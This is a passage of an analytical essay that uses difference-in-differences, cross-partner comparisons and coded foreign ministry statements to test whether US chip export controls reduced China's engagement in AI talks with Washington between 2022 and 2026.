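A comparison of the weeks before and after a chip rule also captures the effects of everything else that changed in that time. An analyst can reduce this problem by also looking at talks over the same period that had little to do with the rule. Suppose Beijing stopped discussing AI with Washington after a rule, but kept discussing drug smuggling with Washington, or AI with Paris. A general decline in relations would then be a poor explanation for the break, and the rule would be a better one.

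### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* takes the change in an affected case and subtracts the change in a comparable unaffected case. Suppose a town raises its parking charges and its shops lose 30 customers a day. In the next town, where charges stay the same, the shops lose 20. Those 20 are an estimate of what the first town would have lost anyway, perhaps because of bad weather, so the higher charges account for the other 10.

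This estimate is right only if the two towns would have lost the same number of customers had the charges stayed the same. Nobody can check that directly, because the charges did change, but it is more plausible if trade in the two towns rose and fell together in earlier months. The charges must also have no effect on the second town. If five drivers a day go there to avoid paying, its shops lose only 15 customers and the estimate rises to 15, although the charges drove away only 10 of the first town's customers.

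### What Beijing cut off over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks: between theatre commanders, on defence policy and on safety at sea (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

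Climate change and drugs have nothing to do with Taiwan, so Beijing was prepared to give up cooperation in one field to punish Washington for something in another. If it treated chip controls the same way, AI talks would be an obvious thing to suspend, since AI is much more closely related to chips than climate change is to Taiwan.

But the two countries had no official AI talks in August 2022, or when Washington introduced the first chip controls nine weeks later. Beijing had also just cut eight other channels, so it had fewer left to cut. It cancelled little in October 2022, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that it cared less about chips than about Taiwan.

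The resumption of these channels is more useful for comparison. In Bali in November 2022, 38 days after the first chip controls, Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks. At Woodside a year later, 29 days after the October 2023 rule tightened the controls, they agreed to resume military contacts and counternarcotics cooperation and to start talks on AI. An analyst can compare AI with counternarcotics. Both went from no cooperation to an agreement to cooperate, so the difference between the two changes is zero. The rise in AI engagement after the October 2023 rule was therefore probably part of a thaw across several issues rather than an effect of the rule.

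However, the zero doesn't show that the rule did no harm. Counternarcotics cooperation was resuming after a suspension, while AI talks were new, and there's no particular reason to think the two would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Xi might also have agreed to something more ambitious on AI without the rule.

Cooperation on drugs and illegal immigration has lasted. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that cooperation in both areas had produced good results. Xi then warned him to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan.

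### Arms control and AI in the summer of 2024

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between AI and another issue comes from six weeks in 2024. On 17 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on a new round of arms control talks with the United States. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said responsibility lay "fully" with Washington, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). The Biden administration had wanted to keep arms control separate from other disputes, a policy it called "compartmentalization", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

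On 27 and 28 August Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks. Lim (2024), in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, reported Beijing's wording as "at an appropriate time", which set no date. They also agreed to a call between theatre commanders, one of the channels China had cancelled over Pelosi's visit.

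On the engagement scale, refusing talks is step 0 and attending them is step 1. The last AI entry below is provisional because it records only a promise to attend.

| Talks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 1: met on 6 November 2023 | 0: halted on 17 July 2024 | −1 |
| AI | 1: met on 14 May 2024 | 1 (provisional): agreed on 28 August 2024 to meet again | 0 |

The difference-in-differences is −1 − 0 = −1. Arms control lost a step that AI kept.

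That result depends heavily on the provisional entry, because the second round of AI talks never took place. A strict coder would leave the entry blank, so the change in the AI talks could not be calculated. Someone who treated the unkept promise as a Chinese refusal would enter 0, which makes the change −1 for both sets of talks and the difference between them zero. That seems too harsh on Beijing, since a US presidential election was due ten weeks after the promise. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told Lim at the time that the AI and military contacts were incremental and "can be walked back".

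If we accept the provisional entry, the comparison shows that Beijing retaliated selectively over Taiwan. It withheld one kind of security talks while agreeing to two others. Five days before the halt, it had also taken a more direct measure by punishing six American military companies and five of their executives, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024).

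The −1 doesn't measure the full effect of the arms sales on diplomacy. Washington's sales to Taiwan were also in the background of the AI talks, so AI is not really an unaffected case. If the sales had made Beijing equally reluctant on both subjects, the subtraction would have given zero despite the damage.

The arms control talks may have been failing anyway. American officials had complained for weeks that China was declining another round and had given no substantive reply to their proposals. Taiwan may have been the reason or a convenient excuse. There had been only one round of each set of talks, so there is no earlier trend to show whether the two normally moved together.

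The individual sales were fairly small. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington approved between December 2023 and June 2024, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million. They total a little over $1 billion, but an analyst who counted only single sales of $1 billion or more would miss all four. In April 2024 Biden also signed a law with $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. Beijing seems to have reacted to the accumulation of these measures. It might react to chip rules in the same way, in which case testing each rule separately would miss the effect.

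None of this shows how chip controls affect AI talks, because the controls were the same in both columns of the table. Washington didn't tighten or loosen them between October 2023 and December 2024. But the August promise shows that Beijing was willing to schedule AI talks while the controls were in force and while it was complaining about them. At the same meeting, Wang told Sullivan that the United States should stop suppressing China's economy and technology, according to the translated Chinese summary in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The dates don't show whether Beijing would have promised more under looser controls.

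The briefing on 17 July contains a smaller comparison that does involve chips. Reporters asked Lin about three American policies. He announced matching restrictions on American officials in response to visa restrictions on Chinese officials, and the halt to arms control talks in response to the arms sales. Asked about American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the chip trade further, he condemned it and urged "relevant countries" to resist coercion, but he suspended nothing. He gave all three answers on the same afternoon, so the general state of US-China relations can't explain the difference. But Washington had already approved the arms sales and was only considering the extra pressure on chips, and governments often wait until a measure is adopted before they retaliate.

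### Retaliation for chip controls

China has responded several times to restrictions on its chip industry. The table pairs the main restrictions, including the equipment controls that Japan and the Netherlands adopted in 2023, with the responses that followed.

| Restriction | Chinese response | State of US–China AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| First US controls, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 | None existed |
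| Japan announces equipment controls, 31 March 2023 | Security review of the US memory-chip maker Micron, the same day; curbs on buying its products, 21 May | None existed |
| Netherlands publishes equipment controls, 30 June 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, 3 July 2023 | None existed |
| US tightening, 17 October 2023 | Export licences for some kinds of graphite, 20 October 2023 | The presidents agreed to start them on 15 November |
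| US tightening, 2 December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December; antitrust investigation of Nvidia, 9 December | Second round promised, no date |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths, 9 October 2025 | None planned |
| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | Next round in preparation |

Some of these pairings are guesses based on timing. China's regulators presented the Micron case as cybersecurity and the Nvidia case as competition law. The Micron review opened on the day of the Japanese announcement, but officials must have prepared it earlier, and the American controls of the previous October are at least as likely a cause. The table leaves out the rare-earth licences of 4 April 2025. They came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs and five days before the US government's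 letter to Nvidia about the H20, so tariffs are the better explanation.

All of China's responses in the table concerned trade or technology. It limited exports, acted against American chip companies or complained to a trade body. There is no public sign that it ever formally suspended AI talks over chips. By contrast, when it suspended arms control talks over Taiwan, it named the talks, announced the halt and gave a reason.

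This pattern is weaker than it looks because, as the last column shows, Beijing rarely had AI talks with Washington to suspend. When Washington tightened controls in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and September 2025, there was no AI dialogue between them. In December 2024 and January 2025, there was only a promise to meet again, made to an administration that was about to leave office. Only the rule of November 2026 came while both governments were preparing another round. Beijing therefore had between one and three chances to suspend the talks, which are too few to show that it avoids doing so.

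United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed that round for 27 November. There seems to be no public report that it took place or that either government cancelled it. If China called it off because of the rule, that would be the first known case of AI talks lost to chip controls, and it would outweigh most of the evidence in the table. If delegates met as planned, the case that AI talks are separate from chip controls would be noticeably stronger.

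China can also refuse talks weeks before anyone announces the refusal. American officials were already complaining that China had declined arms control talks when Lin confirmed it in reply to a question from a state news agency. Beijing could let a round of AI talks lapse in the same way and never be asked about it.

### Why Beijing might spare the AI talks

Beijing seems to care about chip controls, so if it left AI talks alone after a new chip rule, indifference probably wouldn't be the reason. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than anything else at the moment "other than maybe Taiwan", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

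China may have stronger ways to respond to chip controls than withholding talks. American manufacturers need Chinese minerals, and Washington has eased its controls before to keep them coming. The Business Times described a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, under which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China let critical minerals flow. That understanding was under strain even before the remote-access rule, because American officials thought too few rare-earth magnets were arriving. Beijing has less economic leverage in disputes over Taiwan because American arms makers sell little to China, so it withholds things like military and arms control talks instead.

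The comparison also depends on which side wants the talks. Washington had asked for the arms control talks, so halting them deprived the Americans of something they wanted. But if Beijing wants AI talks as a route to American technology, as McGuire thinks, suspending them would hurt Beijing. In that case, Beijing's not having suspended them is weak evidence about how much the controls reduce its willingness to discuss AI risk.

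China didn't immediately use even its usual trade measures to retaliate against the November 2026 rule. The Business Times had pointed out that China's suspended ban on mineral exports would soon give it a chance to put pressure on Washington, but China extended the suspension on 24 November. The pause on rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, and the pauses on controls for lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials also end early that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. Beijing can therefore still retaliate through trade by letting a pause expire.

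But trade and AI talks are less separate than they used to be. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who run the trade negotiations, also led the September 2026 talks on AI. In Geneva, the foreign ministry had led the Chinese side. If He Lifeng walked out of the trade talks over a chip rule now, the AI talks would probably stop too, even if nobody had decided to punish Washington over AI.

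The new arrangement also makes trade a poor comparison for AI, because both subjects now depend on the same truce. American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of a working group on farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The rule didn't stop talks about farming either, but the shared truce means that farm trade isn't an unaffected case to compare with AI. Counternarcotics would be a better choice if its officials answer to someone else.

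### Engagement with other partners

Comparing partners means looking at China's AI talks with different governments. If chip controls made Beijing less willing to talk about AI, its engagement should fall most with the United States, perhaps somewhat with Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict chipmaking equipment, and least with governments that have no comparable controls. These are the better-documented official occasions.

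| Partner | Comparable chip controls? | Dated engagement with China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, on equipment | Military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023; joint statement, 25 November 2026 |
| Japan | Yes, on equipment | Shared declarations such as Bletchley; apparently no official bilateral dialogue on AI risk |
| Britain | No | Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
| France | No | Joint declaration on AI, 6 May 2024; Paris summit, February 2025 |
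| European Union | No | Digital dialogue that covered AI, 18 September 2023 |
| United Nations | No | General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024; Geneva summit, July 2026 |

Comparing the Geneva talks with the French declaration doesn't isolate the effect of chip controls. Xi and Emmanuel Macron issued the declaration in Paris eight days before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. China endorsed a text with France, which didn't restrict its chips (step 4 on the scale), but only attended talks with the United States, which did (step 1 on the stricter reading). The controls could explain this difference, but Xi was also on a state visit to France, and state visits produce joint texts on many subjects. There was no state visit in Geneva, and Washington may not have wanted a joint text.

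In March 2024, however, China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI. Both passed without a vote. The resolutions impose no obligations, and many other countries also sponsored them. Still, the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions within nine months of a major tightening of chip controls, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing refusing to deal with Washington on AI.

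The Netherlands may be the most informative partner because disputes involving chips have soured its relations with China. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines and can't sell its newest ones to China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Yet on 25 November 2026, nine days after the American remote-access rule, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in Beijing. They endorsed international cooperation on AI's opportunities and risks, better multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

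That is a step 4 on the scale. The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen six days earlier also produced an understanding on military AI, but no joint text. So a government can restrict China's chip industry and still get a Chinese signature on AI. The wording China signed was undemanding, though, and China had already endorsed a call for responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, shortly after news broke that the Dutch and Japanese would join the American controls. It then declined to endorse a follow-up text in Seoul in September 2024, four days after the Dutch widened their controls. But South Korea hosted that summit and the text was new, so the Dutch decision is only one of several possible explanations.

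The 2026 statement covered chips as well as AI, calling for continued dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad News, which cited the South China Morning Post. On the same visit, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were for his country to decide, and he opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Dutch controls may have made China more willing to sign, because it had good reason to win over a wavering member of the American coalition. The resentment account implies the opposite effect.

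Japan adopted equipment controls at about the same time as the Netherlands, but it is a poor test because its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan in November 2025 caused a serious row with Beijing. If China has since avoided AI talks with Tokyo, that row explains it at least as well as the chip controls do.

### When the controls change the comparison

The Dutch statement may be a case of *spillover*, meaning that the controls affected a partner meant to serve as the comparison. In the parking example, some of the first town's customers went to the second. Here, Beijing may court other governments because Washington restricts it.

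Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would hold four rounds of AI talks a year with the United States and four with European governments. The controls eliminate one American round, and China responds by adding two European ones. The difference-in-differences estimate is (3 − 4) − (6 − 4) = −3, which is three times the true loss of one American round. If resentment over the controls instead eliminated one European round as well, the estimate would be (3 − 4) − (3 − 4) = 0, and the controls would appear to have had no effect. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of spillover occurred can't tell whether the estimate overstates or understates the loss.

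There is some evidence that Beijing is courting other countries. In July 2026 a large Chinese delegation attended a UN summit on AI in Geneva, while Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American AI companies stayed away. Semafor reported that dozens of Chinese officials and executives spoke there to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia, and offered them freely available Chinese models. A week later, in Shanghai, Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led group of 29 countries, and urged his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

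Chinese spokesmen use nearly the same phrase about chip controls. Lin accused Washington of overstretching national security in July 2024, and his colleague Guo Jiakun repeated the charge the day after the remote-access rule. Xi was therefore making a complaint to other countries that the controls had helped to create. This makes it hard to treat those countries as unaffected by the controls, though it doesn't prove that China wouldn't have approached them otherwise.

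Other US actions also complicate the comparison. The United States had pulled back from many international regulatory bodies, which left more room for China. In June 2026 it abruptly restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Semafor found that the disruption made foreign governments more interested in independence from American technology. Either development could have increased China's engagement with those governments even without chip controls.

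Some of this outreach continues older efforts. Chinese companies had already helped to shape UN standards for facial recognition, and Beijing led the drafting of new UN rules for automated driving. Semafor compares China's supply of cheap AI models to its earlier sales of cheap solar panels and electric vehicles. If Beijing courts developing countries in every industry where it has something to sell, it would probably have done so in AI even without the chip controls, and the controls affected its diplomacy less than the Geneva crowds suggest.

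Most of what China offered in Geneva was also trade promotion. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst, has written that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance". Pitching Chinese models to Zambian ministers is not engagement on AI risk, and an analyst who counted it would find a widening gap between how China treats Washington and how it treats everyone else. Counting only occasions where officials discussed a named risk removes much of that gap, but it would also remove several occasions from the partners table, perhaps including the EU's digital dialogue.

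## What official statements and participants' accounts can show

Beijing blamed arms sales to Taiwan when it halted arms control talks in July 2024. No Chinese official seems to have similarly blamed chip controls for a halt to AI talks. The evidence on how Beijing connects chip controls to AI talks is limited to weaker statements and Americans' recollections of closed meetings.

### Four kinds of statement

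A Chinese official who brings up chip controls may be

1. complaining about them,
2. claiming that they harm cooperation on AI,
3. making cooperation on AI conditional on relief from them, or
4. announcing that China is suspending AI talks because of them.

The list runs from weak evidence to strong, because governments have more to lose by making the later statements. Complaining is easy, but a government that sets a condition looks weak if it later drops it and gets nothing in return, and one that suspends talks loses whatever it hoped to gain from them.

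Chinese officials routinely protest against chip controls, so these protests are weak evidence about AI diplomacy. The foreign ministry protested against the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026. Six days later a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about chips again, and he replied that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Neither statement, as reported, mentioned AI talks.

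The closest thing to an official claim of harm came on 14 September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Guo responded that "confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. He may have had chip controls in mind, but the quoted remark doesn't name them. Even a claim that named them would be partly tactical, because it would give Washington a reason to relax the controls.

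The only evidence that China set an explicit condition comes from Americans. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to former Biden administration officials, the Chinese side in Geneva tied progress on AI safety to the unwinding of the controls. That would be linkage in the full sense, but no Chinese text with such a condition appears to be public. The commerce ministry's threat of November 2026 was conditional, but it didn't mention the AI talks.

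### The two readouts from Geneva

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 produced two official summaries. The American one, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), describes a "candid and constructive" discussion in which American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. It contains nothing about export controls.

The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania published its readout on WeChat, and Geopolitechs reprinted the original. Seven of its eight sentences cover who attended, what the two sides discussed, China's general position on AI and the presidents' earlier agreement. In the other, China states its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The English wording comes from CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese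 government's website.

That sentence is a complaint with no condition attached, and it doesn't mention chips. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) mentions both the chip controls and Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The ministry could have meant either measure or both.

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The Chinese readout shows that US restrictions came up in Geneva, but a historian who had only the American readout might conclude that they didn't.

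The two readouts list the same Chinese bodies: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. McGuire's statement that China "sent diplomats" is therefore incomplete at best. But neither readout names anyone below the heads of delegation, and an official from the industry ministry may know no more about AI models than a diplomat does. The US Commerce Department also took part, so Chinese delegates could have complained about the chip controls directly to the agency that writes them.

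The two governments had also described the agenda slightly differently. The White House said that the talks would be about AI risk and safety. China's foreign ministry said that the two sides had agreed to discuss AI risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). A complaint about export controls fit China's description, but would seem like a diversion to Americans who had prepared for the agenda the White House announced.

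### Who was in the room

The detailed accounts of how the Chinese delegation behaved all date from 2026, two years after the meeting, and apparently all come from the United States. Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American team with Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, gave his account in a WVIA radio interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. The Los Angeles Times spoke to four unnamed people who attended and to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. McGuire and Singer described the talks in articles about what Trump should do next.

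| Source | Present? | Account of the Chinese side | Reason for the emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Yes | Courteous, but played for "geopolitical advantage" | Credit for his own team's seriousness; wants the US to lead in AI |
| Four attendees | Yes | Treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls | Unclear, since they are unnamed |
| Sullivan | No sign of it | Sees American proposals for limits as "a trap" | Wanted the next administration to continue the talks |
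| McGuire | No sign of it | Complained about export controls | Argues for tighter controls |
| Singer | No sign of it | Wanted the controls lifted | Argues for narrow talks and no deal on chips |

These accounts describe different things, though they seem to agree. Complaining about the controls doesn't amount to wanting them lifted, and neither amounts to refusing progress on AI safety until Washington lifts them. Only the unnamed former officials in The Korea Times described such a refusal. Center, who was best placed to know, didn't mention chips in his interview. The interview was short, so the omission may mean little, but it doesn't support the claim that China set this condition.

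The Americans also disagree about why the Chinese showed so little interest in extreme risks. Sullivan thinks the Chinese government found the subject abstract because it cared more about using AI across the economy than about building the most powerful model. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he was sceptical of Chinese claims to be uninterested in human-level AI or ignorant of its dangers. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates may have been feigning indifference, perhaps to improve their bargaining position.

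Five similar accounts would be strong evidence if the five sources had formed their views separately. Suppose an American had a one-in-five chance of mistaking a routine complaint for a demand. The chance that five Americans all made this mistake independently would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five relied on one colleague's notes, the chance that they were all mistaken would still be one in five.

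The American accounts of the Geneva meeting probably share sources. Center, Sullivan, McGuire and Remler served in the same administration, and those who stayed at home presumably learned about the meeting from those who went. The four unnamed attendees may include Center or Remler, and the unnamed former officials may include any of the four named officials. Singer doesn't give a source. Everything Americans have published about the meeting may rest on only two or three people's memories.

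They also share a motive, since officials who had worked on both the controls and the talks would find it more comfortable to blame the poor result on Chinese tactics than on the controls. Supporters of the controls would even welcome a Chinese complaint, because it suggests that the controls hurt China. The Chinese readout confirms the complaint, so this motive is a reason for caution only about the claims that rest on American testimony alone, namely that China brushed aside the discussion of risk and that it set a condition.

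Participants can contradict themselves even when their memories are fresh. Hours after leaving the talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" and then that they "did come up", as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts.

No Chinese delegate to Geneva seems to have published a personal account. The nearest substitute is the readout, because the department that issued it was headed by Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation. Chinese newspapers also published comments from people outside the talks. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) called the dialogue a positive sign and urged Washington to give up "technological protectionism". Experts quoted in Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation*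 (2024) also welcomed the dialogue. Neither article reports what the Chinese delegation had hoped to achieve.

### Three explanations that fit Geneva

If the American accounts are accurate, the Chinese delegates showed little interest in extreme risks and kept returning to export controls. They may have hoped to bargain for relief. They may have resented the October 2023 tightening too much to discuss anything else. Or their government may distrust every American proposal to limit a powerful technology. In that case, they would have dismissed the American worries even without the chip restrictions, and export controls would have been a convenient way to change the subject.

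Sullivan's remark about a trap supports general distrust as an explanation, and McGuire gives a historical reason for that distrust. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Within nine months, the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and a limited test ban. China was not a party to any such crisis, and McGuire thinks its leaders therefore lack the sense of shared danger that made those agreements possible.

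The published accounts lack the details that could distinguish between these explanations. Most importantly, they don't describe any Chinese offer. Such an offer would point to bargaining. Singer's remark that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 implies that somebody proposed one, but he doesn't say who proposed it or whether they did so in Geneva.

China's later conduct is more informative. Six months after Geneva, Xi joined Biden in the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, although Washington hadn't loosened the controls. If China had made all progress on AI safety conditional on relief from the controls, it dropped that condition in Lima without getting any. Perhaps nuclear weapons were an exception. McGuire calls them "likely a class of one", because in his view neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Still, any condition that the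 Chinese set in Geneva was probably an opening position rather than a fixed rule.

The Lima agreement is also evidence against the other two explanations, but only weakly, because it required very little of China. If the Chinese government saw every American limit as a trap, it should have refused this one, and if it was still angry about chip controls, it had an easy opportunity to refuse.

### What scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan say

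Chinese scholars discuss the connection more openly than officials do. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the main obstacles to cooperation are political and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. Xiao wrote that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao also criticized Beijing for not having set out a public agenda.

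BIS did what Xiao had advised against when it released the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI anyway. But Xiao was writing about the conditions for "meaningful progress", and such progress is much harder to observe than a conversation.

Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, said in May 2026 that leaving chip exports to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Like McGuire, Sun advised against linking the two issues.

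Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue. They thought China was willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept chip sales on American terms, under which Nvidia pays Washington a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. They wrote that the dialogue lapsed at the start of Trump's second term, when the planned second round never reached the agenda, but they didn't attribute the lapse to the controls.

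One scholar wants Washington to delay new restrictions, another wants to keep chips out of the talks, and the Fudan researchers treat them as a test of good faith. None of this is government policy. A university researcher may not know what instructions a delegation receives, and three research assistants have even less standing to speak for Beijing than Xiao or Sun does. Xiao's article first appeared in *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine, so it was also an attempt to influence Washington. The advice to avoid new restrictions before talks would suit China whether or not such restrictions do any harm.

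Scholars' writing can still suggest what to look for in official texts. If the government shared Xiao's view, its spokesmen might ask Washington to hold off on new rules before a meeting, or blame a recent rule for a disappointing round of talks.

### Coding the Foreign Ministry's statements

Quoting the angriest statement one can find proves little, because a determined searcher will always find one. A simple coding procedure guards against this.

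1. Collect every foreign ministry statement on AI risk, AI governance or AI talks with the United States over a fixed period, whether or not it mentions chips.
2. Hide the dates from the coders, as far as the text allows, so that they don't know which statements followed a tightening.
3. Give each statement a 0 if it contains no objection to US restrictions, or otherwise the highest number it reaches on the list of four above. Record separately whether it names chips or export controls.
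4. Code the Chinese original first, then the official English version, and note any difference.
5. As with the engagement scale, use two coders and publish their disagreements.

Eight official statements show how it works, though they are far too few for a proper sample. Three are from Guo, including his answer to Amodei's essay. In the other two, he confirmed on 19 May 2026 that the presidents had agreed to hold AI talks (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)), and said on 28 September that China was ready to continue them on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

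Two of the official statements are from Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. On 23 October he called for joint rules that would keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). On 13 November he asked for more cooperation on AI and, in the same passage, opposed the excessive use of security arguments (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)). The others are the Geneva readout, the list of results from the September summit and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, as Global Times reported them.

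| Date | Statement | Code | Names chips or export controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | Geneva readout | 1 | No |
| 19 May 2026 | Guo on the agreement to hold talks | 0 | No |
| 14 September 2026 | Guo on Amodei's essay | 0 or 2 | No |
| 26 September 2026 | Results of the Washington summit | 0 | No |
| 28 September 2026 | Guo on continuing the talks | 0 | No |
| 23 October 2026 | Wang on joint rules | 0 | No |
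| 13 November 2026 | Wang on cooperation and security | 0 or 1 | No |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi in Shenzhen | 0 | No |

There is one clear complaint, two disputable cases and no condition. A researcher who searched only for statements about US restrictions would find the Geneva readout and Guo's protests of November 2026, which are all complaints. China would then seem unable to discuss AI without objecting to the controls.

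Wang's statement of 13 November is a good test of the rules. Chinese spokesmen often accuse Washington of overstretching national security when they mean chip controls, so one coder might give the statement a 1. Another might require an explicit reference to restrictions and give it a 0. Coders should work from the Chinese text that the Communist Party's international department issued, rather than from VOV, a Vietnamese broadcaster.

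Translations of the same statement can differ in tone. The phrase *xianzhi daya* in the Geneva readout became "restrictions and repression" on the government's website, "restrictions and suppression" in Global Times and "restrictions and pressure" in Geopolitechs. All three versions get a 1 here, but a scheme that scored how angry a statement was would give different results depending on the translation.

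Because linkage is so rare, percentage agreement between coders can be high even when they often disagree about which statements contain it. Suppose that two coders read 100 statements and each finds linkage in four, but only two of those statements are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100, but 94 of those are statements in which neither coder found linkage. By chance alone they would agree on 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, is then (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48.

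The commerce ministry's statements need a separate sample, because AI talks now take place partly within the trade negotiations. In Global Times' report, the ministry's spokesman mentioned AI and tariffs but not chips when he announced the New York talks of September 2026.

### What silence proves

Suppose a random sample of 100 statements contained no conditions. If 3% of all such statements did contain one, a sample of 100 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The sample would therefore show that public conditions are rare, but not that there are none. A single real condition, stated before an important meeting, could matter more than 99 statements without one.

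Beijing's silence about suspensions is more informative. It cited Taiwan when it cancelled other talks, so it would probably have cited chip controls if it had formally suspended AI talks over them. But it could still have let talks lapse without explaining why.

Chinese officials may also have a reason to say less about chips than about Taiwan. Beijing wants other governments to know that arms sales to Taiwan have consequences. If it broke off AI talks over chips, it would be admitting that the controls hurt China, even though it tells Chinese companies that they can manage without American chips.

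Analysts have explained the public silence on export controls at the September 2026 summit in different ways. Xi had regularly raised the controls in his meetings with Biden, but China's list of eight results from Washington didn't mention them, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they hadn't come up in the AI talks in New York either. Technology analyst Kyle Chan thinks Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% to 21% in 2026. Paul Triolo suspects that both governments were avoiding anything that might look like a concession at home, and that China had probably sought assurances about new controls in private.

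Greer said that the American side had taken export controls "off the table" where national security was involved. Chinese officials may therefore have stayed silent because they knew the Americans would refuse to discuss the subject.

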